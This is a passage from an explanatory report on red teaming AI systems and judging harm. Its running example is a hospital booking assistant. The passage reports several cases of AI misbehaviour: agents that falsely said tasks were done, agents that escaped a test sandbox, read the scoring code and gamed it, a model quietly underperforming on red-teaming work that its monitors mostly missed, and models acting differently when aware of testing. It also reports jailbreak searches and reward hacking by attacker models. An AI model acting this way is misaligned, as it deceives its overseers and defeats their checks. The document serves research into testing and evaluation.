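Even so, if a hospital found few psychological harms, the result would reflect its instructions as well as its assistant. But programs carried out all the attacks, so the experiment does not show that people are needed to do so. It also does not show how well attackers find failures that nobody specified, because every set of instructions named a harm, and the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many unexpected kinds of harm they found.

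### AI auditors with a broad brief

An AI auditor is a language model that investigates another model and chooses its own questions as it goes. If an auditor can work from a brief such as "find out what is wrong with this model", a person is no longer needed to change the question.

Some auditors are given more direction than others. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, an open-source auditing framework from 2025, as a way to test suspicions that researchers specify. Other auditing agents from 2025 were given less direction when looking for concerning behaviour, such as deception and hidden goals. Anthropic used them to test Claude Opus 4 before release.

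Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an auditor finds a hidden behaviour without being told what to look for. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained it not to confess. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, was told only that there was something to find. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if another model judged that any of the guesses matched the planted behaviour.

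The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs with an ordinary chat window, and adding the best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. That tool used a helper model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal its behaviour. The tool helped far more with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions than with those that had learned it from examples. Among models trained on examples, the gain largely disappeared if they had also received the stronger training against confession.

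Giving the auditor transcripts from Petri lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9 percent. Petri had worked from its 106 default starting instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With the transcripts, the auditor recognised a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes on a behaviour involving animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A person's choice of starting instructions had influenced what the auditor noticed, even though the auditor's own brief was open.

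The 58 percent figure is hard to apply to real systems. Haiku 4.5 was a small model with a limited budget, and current auditors would probably do better. But a developer does not know in advance that there is exactly one thing to find and has no answer key, so somebody has to decide which of ten guesses describe a real problem. Sheshadri and colleagues also do not report having human investigators examine the same models, so the study does not show whether people would have found more.

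Testers given a broad brief have to both anticipate a bad behaviour and get a model to show it. Slocum and colleagues separate these two jobs. They first reproduced the four behaviours from the Hugging Face incident in test environments they built by hand. This was slow, and they say it succeeded only because they knew what they were looking for. They then gave an AI auditor a general description of each behaviour and little or nothing about the incident. The auditor invented a task, simulated the surroundings and monitored what the target model did, while a separate model judged the outcome.

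The auditor reproduced all four behaviours. Asking other agents for help was by far the rarest and took most of the computing power. When another model reviewed each batch of attempts and suggested ideas for the next, the computing power needed for an 80 percent chance of seeing this behaviour fell by a factor of 2.2. The second job therefore increasingly depends on how much computing power is available. Slocum and colleagues did not try to automate the first job, which they call an open problem.

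The hand-built tests also revealed a kind of failure that nobody had listed. Some of the agents under test found a flaw in the service meant to contain them, downloaded the test's source code and read how it scored them. They then changed their behaviour to match what they thought the scoring rewarded. Slocum and colleagues had to leave those runs out of their results.

A few of OpenAI's internal tests come closer to an open search for failures that arose naturally. In only six of the debugging tasks for GPT-5.6, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour, or a faulty training environment, that turned up in OpenAI's own research, with no hint about what to look for. The two larger versions of GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.5 on the debugging tasks as a whole, but OpenAI says they still solve only some of the difficult ones.

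Automation is much more effective once a failure has a definition and a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods that significantly reduced ten common failures, including deception and flattery, and the improvements carried over to larger models. Tests chosen in advance measured whether each fix had worked.

If the target model can tell that it is being tested, AI auditors could also miss failures that appear only when it believes the situation is real, however many simulated sessions they run. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that a judge model concluded in 43 percent of the audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices. The figure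 for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

The auditor may also perform below its ability. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that its monitors mostly missed this.

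AI auditors can therefore find some failures without being told what to look for, so it is no longer safe to claim that only a person can change the question. But in each of these tests, researchers already knew what there was to find. A direct test would give people and AI auditors the same untampered system, the same open brief and a comparable budget. Judges who did not know whether a person or an AI made each finding would then rate how new and how serious it was. None of these studies made that comparison.

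### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) encouraged 20 AI researchers to probe six AI agents over two weeks and break them in whatever way they could think of. Four of the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and keep notes from one day to the next, and used email and the chat service Discord. Each also had an owner, whose instructions it was supposed to follow. Some of the researchers talked to the agents as owners and others as outsiders.

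One researcher tested whether an agent would tell its owner a secret that someone else had confided to it. She emailed it a made-up password. The agent revealed that there was a secret but not what it was. She then pressed it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting its whole email account, and did so after she approved. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The agent had wiped its own email set-up, which the owner then had to reinstall.

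A judge checking only whether the agent disclosed the password would have recorded a pass. The researcher was testing for one failure, saw a different one, and could follow it up because she was free to change her question.

Shapira and colleagues report 11 such cases and at least ten significant security breaches. The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, and one gave an outsider a list of 124 emails. Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. The researchers also describe five failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to tamper directly with stored data.

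They aimed to show that serious failures could happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they occur. Many of the 11 cases, such as leaked personal data and impersonation of an owner, are kinds of failure that security testers already look for. The reset email account is a better example of one that would not have been on a list of things to test. No AI auditor examined the same agents, so the study shows that people with an open brief can find such failures, but not that people are needed to find them. The testers were also all AI researchers, and a ward clerk would probably have tried different things and been surprised by different results.

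The live setting probably helped as much as the open brief. The email account was real, so the owner could open it and see that the agent's report was false. In a simulated session, the auditor makes up the contents of the mailbox as it goes, so a mismatch between the agent's report and the mailbox will appear only if the auditor keeps track of both. The hospital's false confirmations are a failure of this type, and the simplest way to catch them is to let testers use a working copy of the booking system.

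### How people and programs share the search

A person can find a new case, a program can generate variants of it, and people can then review what the program flags. Suppose the tester who noticed the false confirmation reports it. The hospital adds it to the test plan, and a program requests cancellations in a thousand different ways, such as by nickname, in Polish, or two at a time. A clerk then reviews the cases where the assistant's message and the booking system disagree. Some of these mismatches are only due to a delay of a few seconds, but others might reveal a further problem, such as the assistant cancelling the wrong child's appointment when a parent has booked for two.

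Once someone has reported a false confirmation, false confirmations are a specified failure, and a program can search for them more cheaply than a person can. Something similar may have happened after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published less than two months later, has a section on unintended communication between agents.

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, studied the step in which a program produces variants. They started with RainbowPlus, an automated attack program that rewrites a stock of test requests to fit different risk categories and styles of attack. They added personas, short descriptions of who is supposed to be asking, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The program can use a fixed persona or make up a new one for each request. When it makes one up, a judge model scores how well the new persona suits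 the request, and the program keeps it unless the old one scores higher.

Personas raised the attack success rate (here, the share of attempts that worked) without making the attacks more alike, though the size of the gain depended on the persona and the method. The harmful requests came from an existing collection, HarmBench. The personas widened the range of approaches to those harms, but the published success rates don't cover harms outside the collection.

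Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a generated persona only approximates a real person's point of view, so they also built a version in which people write the personas and the AI suggests variants. Eleven industry practitioners tried it. The suggestions led them to try directions they would not have thought of, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. Participants writing in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than those writing about somebody else. The study is small and relies heavily on what participants said about the tool, but it suggests that people can get ideas from the AI as well as supply them.

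Simulated people have limits in other kinds of testing too. Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could carry out an influence campaign, and classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated rather than human.

Dreadnode's *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes an agent that automates more of the work. The agent takes a goal in plain language, chooses among more than 45 attack methods, runs them, sorts the findings by severity and writes the report. In Dreadnode's own case study, about 85 percent of attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model succeeded, and nobody had to write any code. A person still has to name the harm, so the agent speeds up the search for failures that someone has already specified.

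OpenAI divided the work on a much larger scale for GPT-5.6. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without redesign. The automated search used over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to about 80 years on one of OpenAI's reference chips. The best jailbreak it found got past all the safeguards on 10 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the jailbreak no longer worked on any of the tasks.

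Four outside red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, using both human experts and programs. AISI tested the safeguards separately and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI does not say how much of AISI's work people did by hand, so this result may not be a win for people over programs. Unlike a real attacker, AISI could also read the exact wording of the policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and could see immediately whether an attempt had triggered a filter. A universal jailbreak is a specified failure, so the episode shows that a huge automated search can miss routes to a known harm, but not whether people or programs would notice an unknown one.

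Developers also turn findings into fixed tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checks against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, new rounds of automated attacks, and test requests drawn partly from human red teaming. Fixed tests are good at catching known weaknesses that return. In autumn 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio ran one of its usual tests on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with some of the filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests, although earlier models in a similar state had refused them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

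None of this replaces the first step, in which somebody runs into a case that was not in the plan. Developers get some of these cases from people who are not testing. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counts casual reports from staff who tried the model among its main evidence about the model's behaviour, alongside the automated audit. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a similar section of informal reports, and also covers outside red teaming and a live bug bounty for prompt injection. Still, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that some misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. For the hospital, the equivalent of a pilot would be a few weeks in which receptionists use the assistant for real bookings and can easily report anything odd, whether or not it is on the list.

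## Deciding what counts as harm

When receptionists report odd replies, or an overnight run produces thousands of replies, someone has to decide which ones are failures. Having people review thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers usually use an automated judge.

### How an automated judge works and how it fails

The simplest automated judge searches a reply for a pattern, such as another patient's date of birth. A judge model is more flexible. It takes the tester's request, the reply and a written rule, and produces a score. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict.

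In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to attack other models in pursuit of any goal described in plain language. During training, a judge model scored the attacked models' replies against a rubric that another model had written for each goal. For new goals, the researchers relied on detectors, most of which look for fixed patterns.

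The researchers say that human evaluation would have been preferable, but that deciding whether some replies were harmful takes specialist expertise. Judge models can check for almost anything but may do so inconsistently. Detectors are accurate about the pattern they check for, but they miss harm that takes another form and can mistake an unfamiliar refusal for a successful attack. The researchers did not train or evaluate their attacker specifically for languages other than English. For some new goals, the measured success rate was zero because an earlier step had altered the goal, so the attacker pursued one goal while the detector checked for another. A measured success rate of zero can therefore result from a failed measurement even when the model is unsafe.

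An attacker that is rewarded whenever the judge flags a reply can also learn to elicit whatever triggers a flag, harmful or not, which is called reward hacking. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker directly on a single detector, they saw simpler attacks and more reward hacking. They saw little reward hacking after switching to many goals with varied rubrics. Nasr and colleagues warn that judge models can be fooled in the same ways as the models they judge. In their tests of 12 defences, they checked the attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring.

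Judge models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tested them with small changes, such as reformatting or paraphrasing, and found no set-up that was reliable throughout.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of automated judges with those of people. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models and used a judge called StrongREJECT to flag harmful replies. People rated 6,642 of the flagged replies and confirmed only 1,437 (22 percent) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset in which half the replies were harmful, and on average these did only slightly better than chance. Combining the judges did not fix this, because on some kinds of request they were almost unanimous and still wrong.

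These results exaggerate how bad the judges are in ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply, so the test left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The four judges were fairly old, and current models would probably do better. But borderline replies matter a great deal when an attack makes thousands of attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, there is an even chance of at least one false flag after 23 harmless replies and a 95 percent chance after 100. In one of the study's comparisons, correcting for false flags moved an attack that sends many altered copies of a request from the highest success rate to the lowest.

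### Correcting a judge's count

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading count when failures are rare. Suppose the hospital's overnight run produces 10,000 replies, of which 1 percent are harmful. The judge catches 90 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
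| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 3.87 percent of replies as harmful, almost four times the true rate, and only 23 percent of its flags are correct. If 30 percent of the replies were harmful, about 93 percent of the same judge's flags would be correct. A judge can therefore appear highly accurate on a test set with many harmful examples and still produce mostly false alarms on an assistant that rarely gives harmful replies.

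To correct the estimate, clinicians label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's catch rate *c* (the share of harmful replies it flags) and its false-alarm rate *w* (the share of harmless replies it flags). If the true share of harmful replies is *h*, the judge will flag a share *f* = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*w*. Solving for *h* gives:

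*h* = (*f* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

For the hospital, this is (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0087 / 0.87, or 1 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula and a confidence interval to show how uncertain the result is.

The corrected estimate can be very uncertain. If the clinicians had found a false-alarm rate of 2 percent in their sample instead of 3, the corrected estimate would have been 2.1 percent. At 4 percent, it would have been slightly below zero, which is impossible. The clinicians would have to label about 1,100 harmless replies to estimate the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point.

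*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that errors in the correction grow as the judge gets worse. In the formula, *c* − *w* shrinks towards zero as the judge's accuracy approaches chance, so small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in the result. The paper also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and applying them to another, which can make the models appear to differ when they do not. A judge's accuracy can vary between models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly classified 45 percent of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58 percent of another's. The hospital would need new human labels whenever it changed the model or the method of attack.

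Clinicians could instead read all 387 flagged replies and discard the 297 false alarms. That is a manageable amount of work, but it wouldn't find the ten harmful replies that the judge missed among the 9,613 it didn't flag. A random sample of 500 unflagged replies would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none of the ten. Finding none would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with nearly 60 missed failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for flagged replies because removing false alarms takes reviewers much less work than finding missed harm.

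### How well people agree

These corrections treat the clinicians' labels as the truth. One check is to have two people label the same replies independently and see how often they agree. Some of their agreement will be luck, especially if almost everything is harmless. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, allows for this:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of replies on which the raters agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

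Suppose two nurses rate 100 replies. Both mark the same 10 as harmful and the same 80 as harmless, and each marks five others as harmful that the other marks as harmless. They agree on 90 percent of the replies. Since each marks 15 replies as harmful, they would agree on 74.5 percent by chance (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A third nurse who marked every reply harmless without reading any would agree with either of them 85 percent of the time, but with a kappa of zero.

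Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy. Two nurses who share the same false belief about a drug will agree perfectly.

Carelessness is one cause of disagreement. A tired nurse misreads a reply and would change her mind on a second look. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that annotators sometimes revised their verdicts when they saw the same item again. Training, shorter shifts and a second reader all help reduce these errors.

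Raters also disagree when the rule is unclear. If the hospital prohibits "medical advice", one nurse may think this covers telling a patient to drink water before a scan and another may not, even though both are paying attention. The remedy is for someone with authority over the rule to clarify it.

Careful raters who understand the rule can still disagree because they interpret the reply differently. A majority vote hides this kind of disagreement. If one in five raters belongs to the group that a reply insults, the majority can judge the reply acceptable even when every rater from that group objects. To tell the causes of disagreement apart, organisers can show raters some items twice, ask for their reasons, and check whether their disagreements correlate with their backgrounds.

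### Whether the judge's identity matters

Google DeepMind's *STAR* study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,360 English conversations in which 225 people tried to make a model break a content rule. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the explanations and added another rating, and the researchers kept all three. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields. When an attack targeted people of a particular gender or ethnicity, the annotators normally belonged to that group, but the researchers also collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison.

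Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases. For outsiders, the paper gives 30 percent in its text and 39 percent in a table. The higher figure is more plausible, because the same table gives 41 percent for outsiders on each of the two rules. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for hate speech (50 against 41 percent) but not for stereotypes (44 against 41 percent).

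The groups also noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more likely to accept a disclaimer as a sign that the model had behaved well.

Half of the attacks on each group came from its own members, who were not significantly more successful than outsiders. The study is therefore evidence that identity matters for judging harm, at least for hate speech, but not that it affects whether an attack succeeds.

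Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. This statistic is similar to kappa and can handle many raters and graded scales. Some of the disagreement came from rules that didn't make clear, for example, whether a fictional story containing a stereotype counted as promoting it.

Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons for preferring judges from the affected group. These judges have expertise, because they know what an insult means to the people it targets, and they have a stronger claim to decide, because the harm falls on them. The first reason can be tested, and a model that had learned enough about a community might judge harm as well as its members do. Even then, the second reason would hold. A higher rate of objections does not show that one group is more accurate, since the study had no independent measure of harm.

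### Local knowledge in Singapore's challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a larger test of cultural bias in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an in-person event for 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, followed by an online round with more than 300 people. Participants tested four models in English and regional languages. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers, and to flag any biased reply and explain why it was biased. Annotators then accepted or rejected each flag, and testers earned points for accepted flags.

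Some of the biased replies would look harmless to a judge who didn't know the local stereotypes. A tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave them Chinese, Indian and Malay names respectively, which matched local stereotypes. There are six ways to assign three names to three offences, so a single reply could match by chance, and it would take repeated trials to show that the model favours the stereotype.

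In another case, Thai testers gave a model a false and insulting meaning for an idiom that usually refers to someone clever or experienced. The model repeated the insult. A judge who did not know the idiom would have had no reason to object.

The table shows the verdicts from the in-person event.

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged by testers | 829 | 1,380 |
| Flags accepted | 408 (49%) | 927 (67%) |
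| Flags rejected | 408 | 449 |
| Disputed | 13 | 4 |
| Who judged | IMDA-affiliated staff | An annotator appointed for each country |

IMDA takes the 18-point gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, while acknowledging that the testers' language skills and other factors affected the results. But different people judged the two sets, so the gap could also come from differences between the judges. The percentages are shares of flagged replies, so they depend on how readily testers raised a flag. One way to check would be to have the same bilingual annotators judge a sample from both sets.

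IMDA calls annotation "a highly subjective exercise" and the most difficult part of the project. Annotators had a guide and half a day of training but struggled to label borderline replies as either "harmful" or "not harmful". One tester, for example, flagged a model for suggesting that a man from the Indian state of Bihar look for a partner in Bihar's cities. IMDA thought penalising this might be unfair, because many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

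### Automated judges compared with experts and affected groups

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked 175 disabled people in the United States and India to rate social media comments for ableism (prejudice against disabled people) from 0 to 10. Four American and four Indian AI models rated the same comments. The table shows average scores for the comments already classed as ableist.

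| Rater | Average ableism score |
|---|---|
| Disabled participants in the US | 6.5 |
| Disabled participants in India | 7.0 |
| American models | 7.6 to 9.3 |
| Indian models | 4.0 to 7.0 |

Phutane and Vashistha conclude that Western models overestimate harm and Indian models underestimate it. These averages fit the first conclusion well, but they support the second for only two of the four Indian models. The other two almost exactly matched the Indian participants, though all four gave lower ratings than those participants on a separate toxicity scale. All eight models were more tolerant of comments in Hindi than in English.

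The two groups of people also differed from each other. Their ableism ratings correlated at only 0.55, and Indian participants gave more weight in their explanations to the speaker's intention and relationship to the listener. A hospital that asked disabled people to judge harm would therefore still have to choose which groups to include.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four models recognised language about autism but often missed what made it offensive. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants compared annotations by GPT-4o with those by trained members of the disability community. Participants agreed with both equally but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and accessible, although they valued the emotional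 depth and cultural grounding of the human ones. This counts against the idea that only members of a group can explain a harm to it. But the study mainly tested how people responded to explanations, and a model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong score.

Results also vary by language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one from 2024 in which GPT-4 and people judged answers in several languages. Their agreement averaged 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, another relative of Cohen's, when they chose the better of two answers. It was only 0.31 when they scored each answer separately, as a judge of harm usually does, and was particularly low for Bengali and Odia. Some of the reviewed studies never checked their automated judge against people.

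*IndicSafeEval* (2026) is more favourable to automated judges. Native speakers of Indian languages rated replies to jailbreak attempts, and their ratings matched the automated judge's more closely when the choice was simply safe or unsafe than when the scores were graded. The researchers conclude that the judge is an effective substitute for people, but they had given the annotators the same policy and scoring guidelines as the judge. Close agreement therefore shows that the judge can apply those guidelines, not that the guidelines cover what local people would consider harmful. This may explain part of the conflict between studies, since automated judges seem to do better when everyone works from the same written rule than when people give their own view of an insult.

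In the ten-language test by Vij and colleagues, government institutes from several countries compared an automated judge with their own annotators. They found the judge promising as a baseline but thought that people were still necessary for subtle harms or replies with mixed signals. In five languages, including Malay and Telugu, the tested models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial or suggestive harmful instructions. A judge that gives too much weight to the warning will count such a reply as safe. A follow-up, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judge models and still had people check their verdicts.

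### Scoring the request and the response separately

The harm in a reply also depends on who is asking and why. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets and found that their ideas of risk tended to overlook the context and the particular user. For example, a reply confirming that Mrs Lee has an appointment on Tuesday is helpful if she asked for it, but dangerous if an estranged relative did.

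The AI company Scale, which sells red teaming, deals with part of this problem by giving each conversation two scores. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain that graders score what the user asked for before they read the model's response, because the same request would look more malicious after a dangerous response than after a harmless one. Graders then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

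The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. A program that scans for security weaknesses is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders judge the whole conversation, since an attacker may split a job into pieces that look harmless. They also ignore cover stories and score what the user is actually asking for. A model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request, and a judge looking only for harmful replies would miss that failure.

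This method should make disagreements easier to diagnose, because it shows whether graders differ over the request or the response, but Oathout and colleagues do not report whether it improves agreement. In their account, people and automated judges do different jobs. Cybersecurity experts decide whether something an AI agent has built is dangerous, while a judge model scored six models' responses to 1,849 prompts written by people. The judge found violations on 44 percent of prompts for the worst model and under 1 percent for the best two. A judge with a 3 percent false-alarm rate would have reported violations on about 3 percent of prompts even if those two models had never failed, so Scale's judge must raise few false alarms on them. The figures do not show how many violations it missed.

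### When an automated judge is enough

Some tests have a built-in definition of success. In Singapore's next challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. A participant succeeded by obtaining a hidden "flag" with permitted techniques. A program can check a flag in any language, which mostly avoids the problems annotators had with bias.

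A judge model can be enough when the rule is clear and people have recently measured its errors on the same model, language and kind of attack. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that judge models are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments, but did not test whether the judges could withstand an attack. If an attacker has trained against the judge, its old error rates no longer apply, and people need to check the results again.

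For the hospital, the division might look like this.

| Question about a reply | Suitable judge |
|---|---|
| Does it contain another patient's booking code? | A program that searches for the code |
| Did it give the emergency number when the written emergency rule required it? | A judge model, with clinicians checking samples of both flagged and unflagged replies |
| Was it dangerous to offer this patient an appointment on Thursday? | Clinicians |
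| Was it demeaning to a deaf patient? | Several deaf patients, who give their reasons |

The deaf patients may not agree with one another. If a third of them find a reply insulting and the rest do not, more careful rating will not resolve the disagreement, and the hospital's managers will have to decide whether the assistant may keep giving that reply.

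## Who tests and how an exercise is run

The hospital's choice of testers affects what it finds. For example, it will find out what deaf patients think of the assistant only if it asks some of them to test it. The hospital can use its own staff, invite outside experts, pay crowdworkers (people who work by the hour or the task, usually through an agency or website), hold a public contest, or recruit people from the communities that the assistant might harm.

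| Testers | Cost | Access | Skill | Typical findings | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Salaries all year round | Code, logs and unfinished versions | Knows the system well | Faults in how the model, database and permissions fit together | Shares the builders' assumptions and their bosses |
| Invited experts | Fees, plus staff time to brief them | Whatever the developer grants, often before release | Deep in one field | Dangerous or wrong answers in that field | Other fields, and how ordinary people use the system |
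| Crowdworkers | Rises with the number of hours | Usually a chat window | Mixed | Many examples of known harms | Specialist subjects, and faults behind the chat window |
| Public contest | Prizes, an organiser and computing power | A copy of the system, with set goals | From beginners to a few of the best | New attacks that reach the set goals | Accidents, and harms that earn no prize |
| Affected communities | Fees, recruitment, interpreters and support | Usually the finished product | Knows how a harm works in daily life | Insults and false assumptions that others miss | Technical faults, and groups that nobody invited |

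These are only tendencies, and a large exercise will often combine several kinds of tester.

### In-house teams and invited experts

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. While testing an AI service that processes videos, the team found an outdated component that might have let an attacker reach internal systems. The flaw was not in the AI model, and a tester with only a chat window would probably have missed it.

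Judge models could handle simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but the team needed specialists to assess replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The team also tested a model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, even though Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for languages with less text to train on. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. The regional experts should help with languages and cultures that the in-house team does not know.

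OpenAI has invited outside experts to test its models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of their work. Red teamers found that the speech version of GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice. Scientists also assessed how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments.

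OpenAI also uses outside testers to reduce conflicts of interest, or the appearance of them. These testers are only partly independent, because OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, and the company chooses which version of the model the testers see.

This kind of testing takes a lot of time and money, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to do it on a large scale. It can also give the experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business, because they see a model before their competitors do. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The paper doesn't state how many testers there were or how much they were paid.

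Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,500 hours of red teaming on Beam, a model that anyone can download. Reflection commissioned 1,000 hours from the company Handshake and 500 from another, Mercor. The work covered 13 kinds of harm, ranging from biological weapons to copyright, or about 115 hours each if divided evenly. Reflection does not give the number of testers or their qualifications, which makes the total hard to interpret, because a hundred people working 15 hours each would probably find different things from ten people working 150.

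Reflection made more than 2,000 attempts of its own over 96 hours, guided by a list of 19 families of attack. It also used Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts seldom worked, but in areas such as cybersecurity and prompt injection the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios. Reflection used failures from earlier rounds of the outside red teaming in Beam's training.

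Red teamers may be permanent staff, contractors, volunteers, crowdworkers or end users. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) expect working conditions and risks to vary widely between these groups. Non-disclosure agreements often hide the details from outsiders, which may be one reason why pay figures are scarce except for contests, where organisers advertise the prizes.

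### Contests and bounties

Many later contests have run online for several weeks, unlike the 2023 exercise at DEF CON. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) set out the rules for a small contest. A much larger one, described on Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* page, had funding from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and experts from the British and American government institutes served as judges. Gray Swan relaunched its contest site for AI agents in October 2026 (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

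| Contest | When | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's LLMail-Inject | Until 20 January 2025 | $10,000 |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Three weeks in late 2025 | $40,000 |
| Gray Swan's relaunched Arena | From October 2026 | $300,000 |

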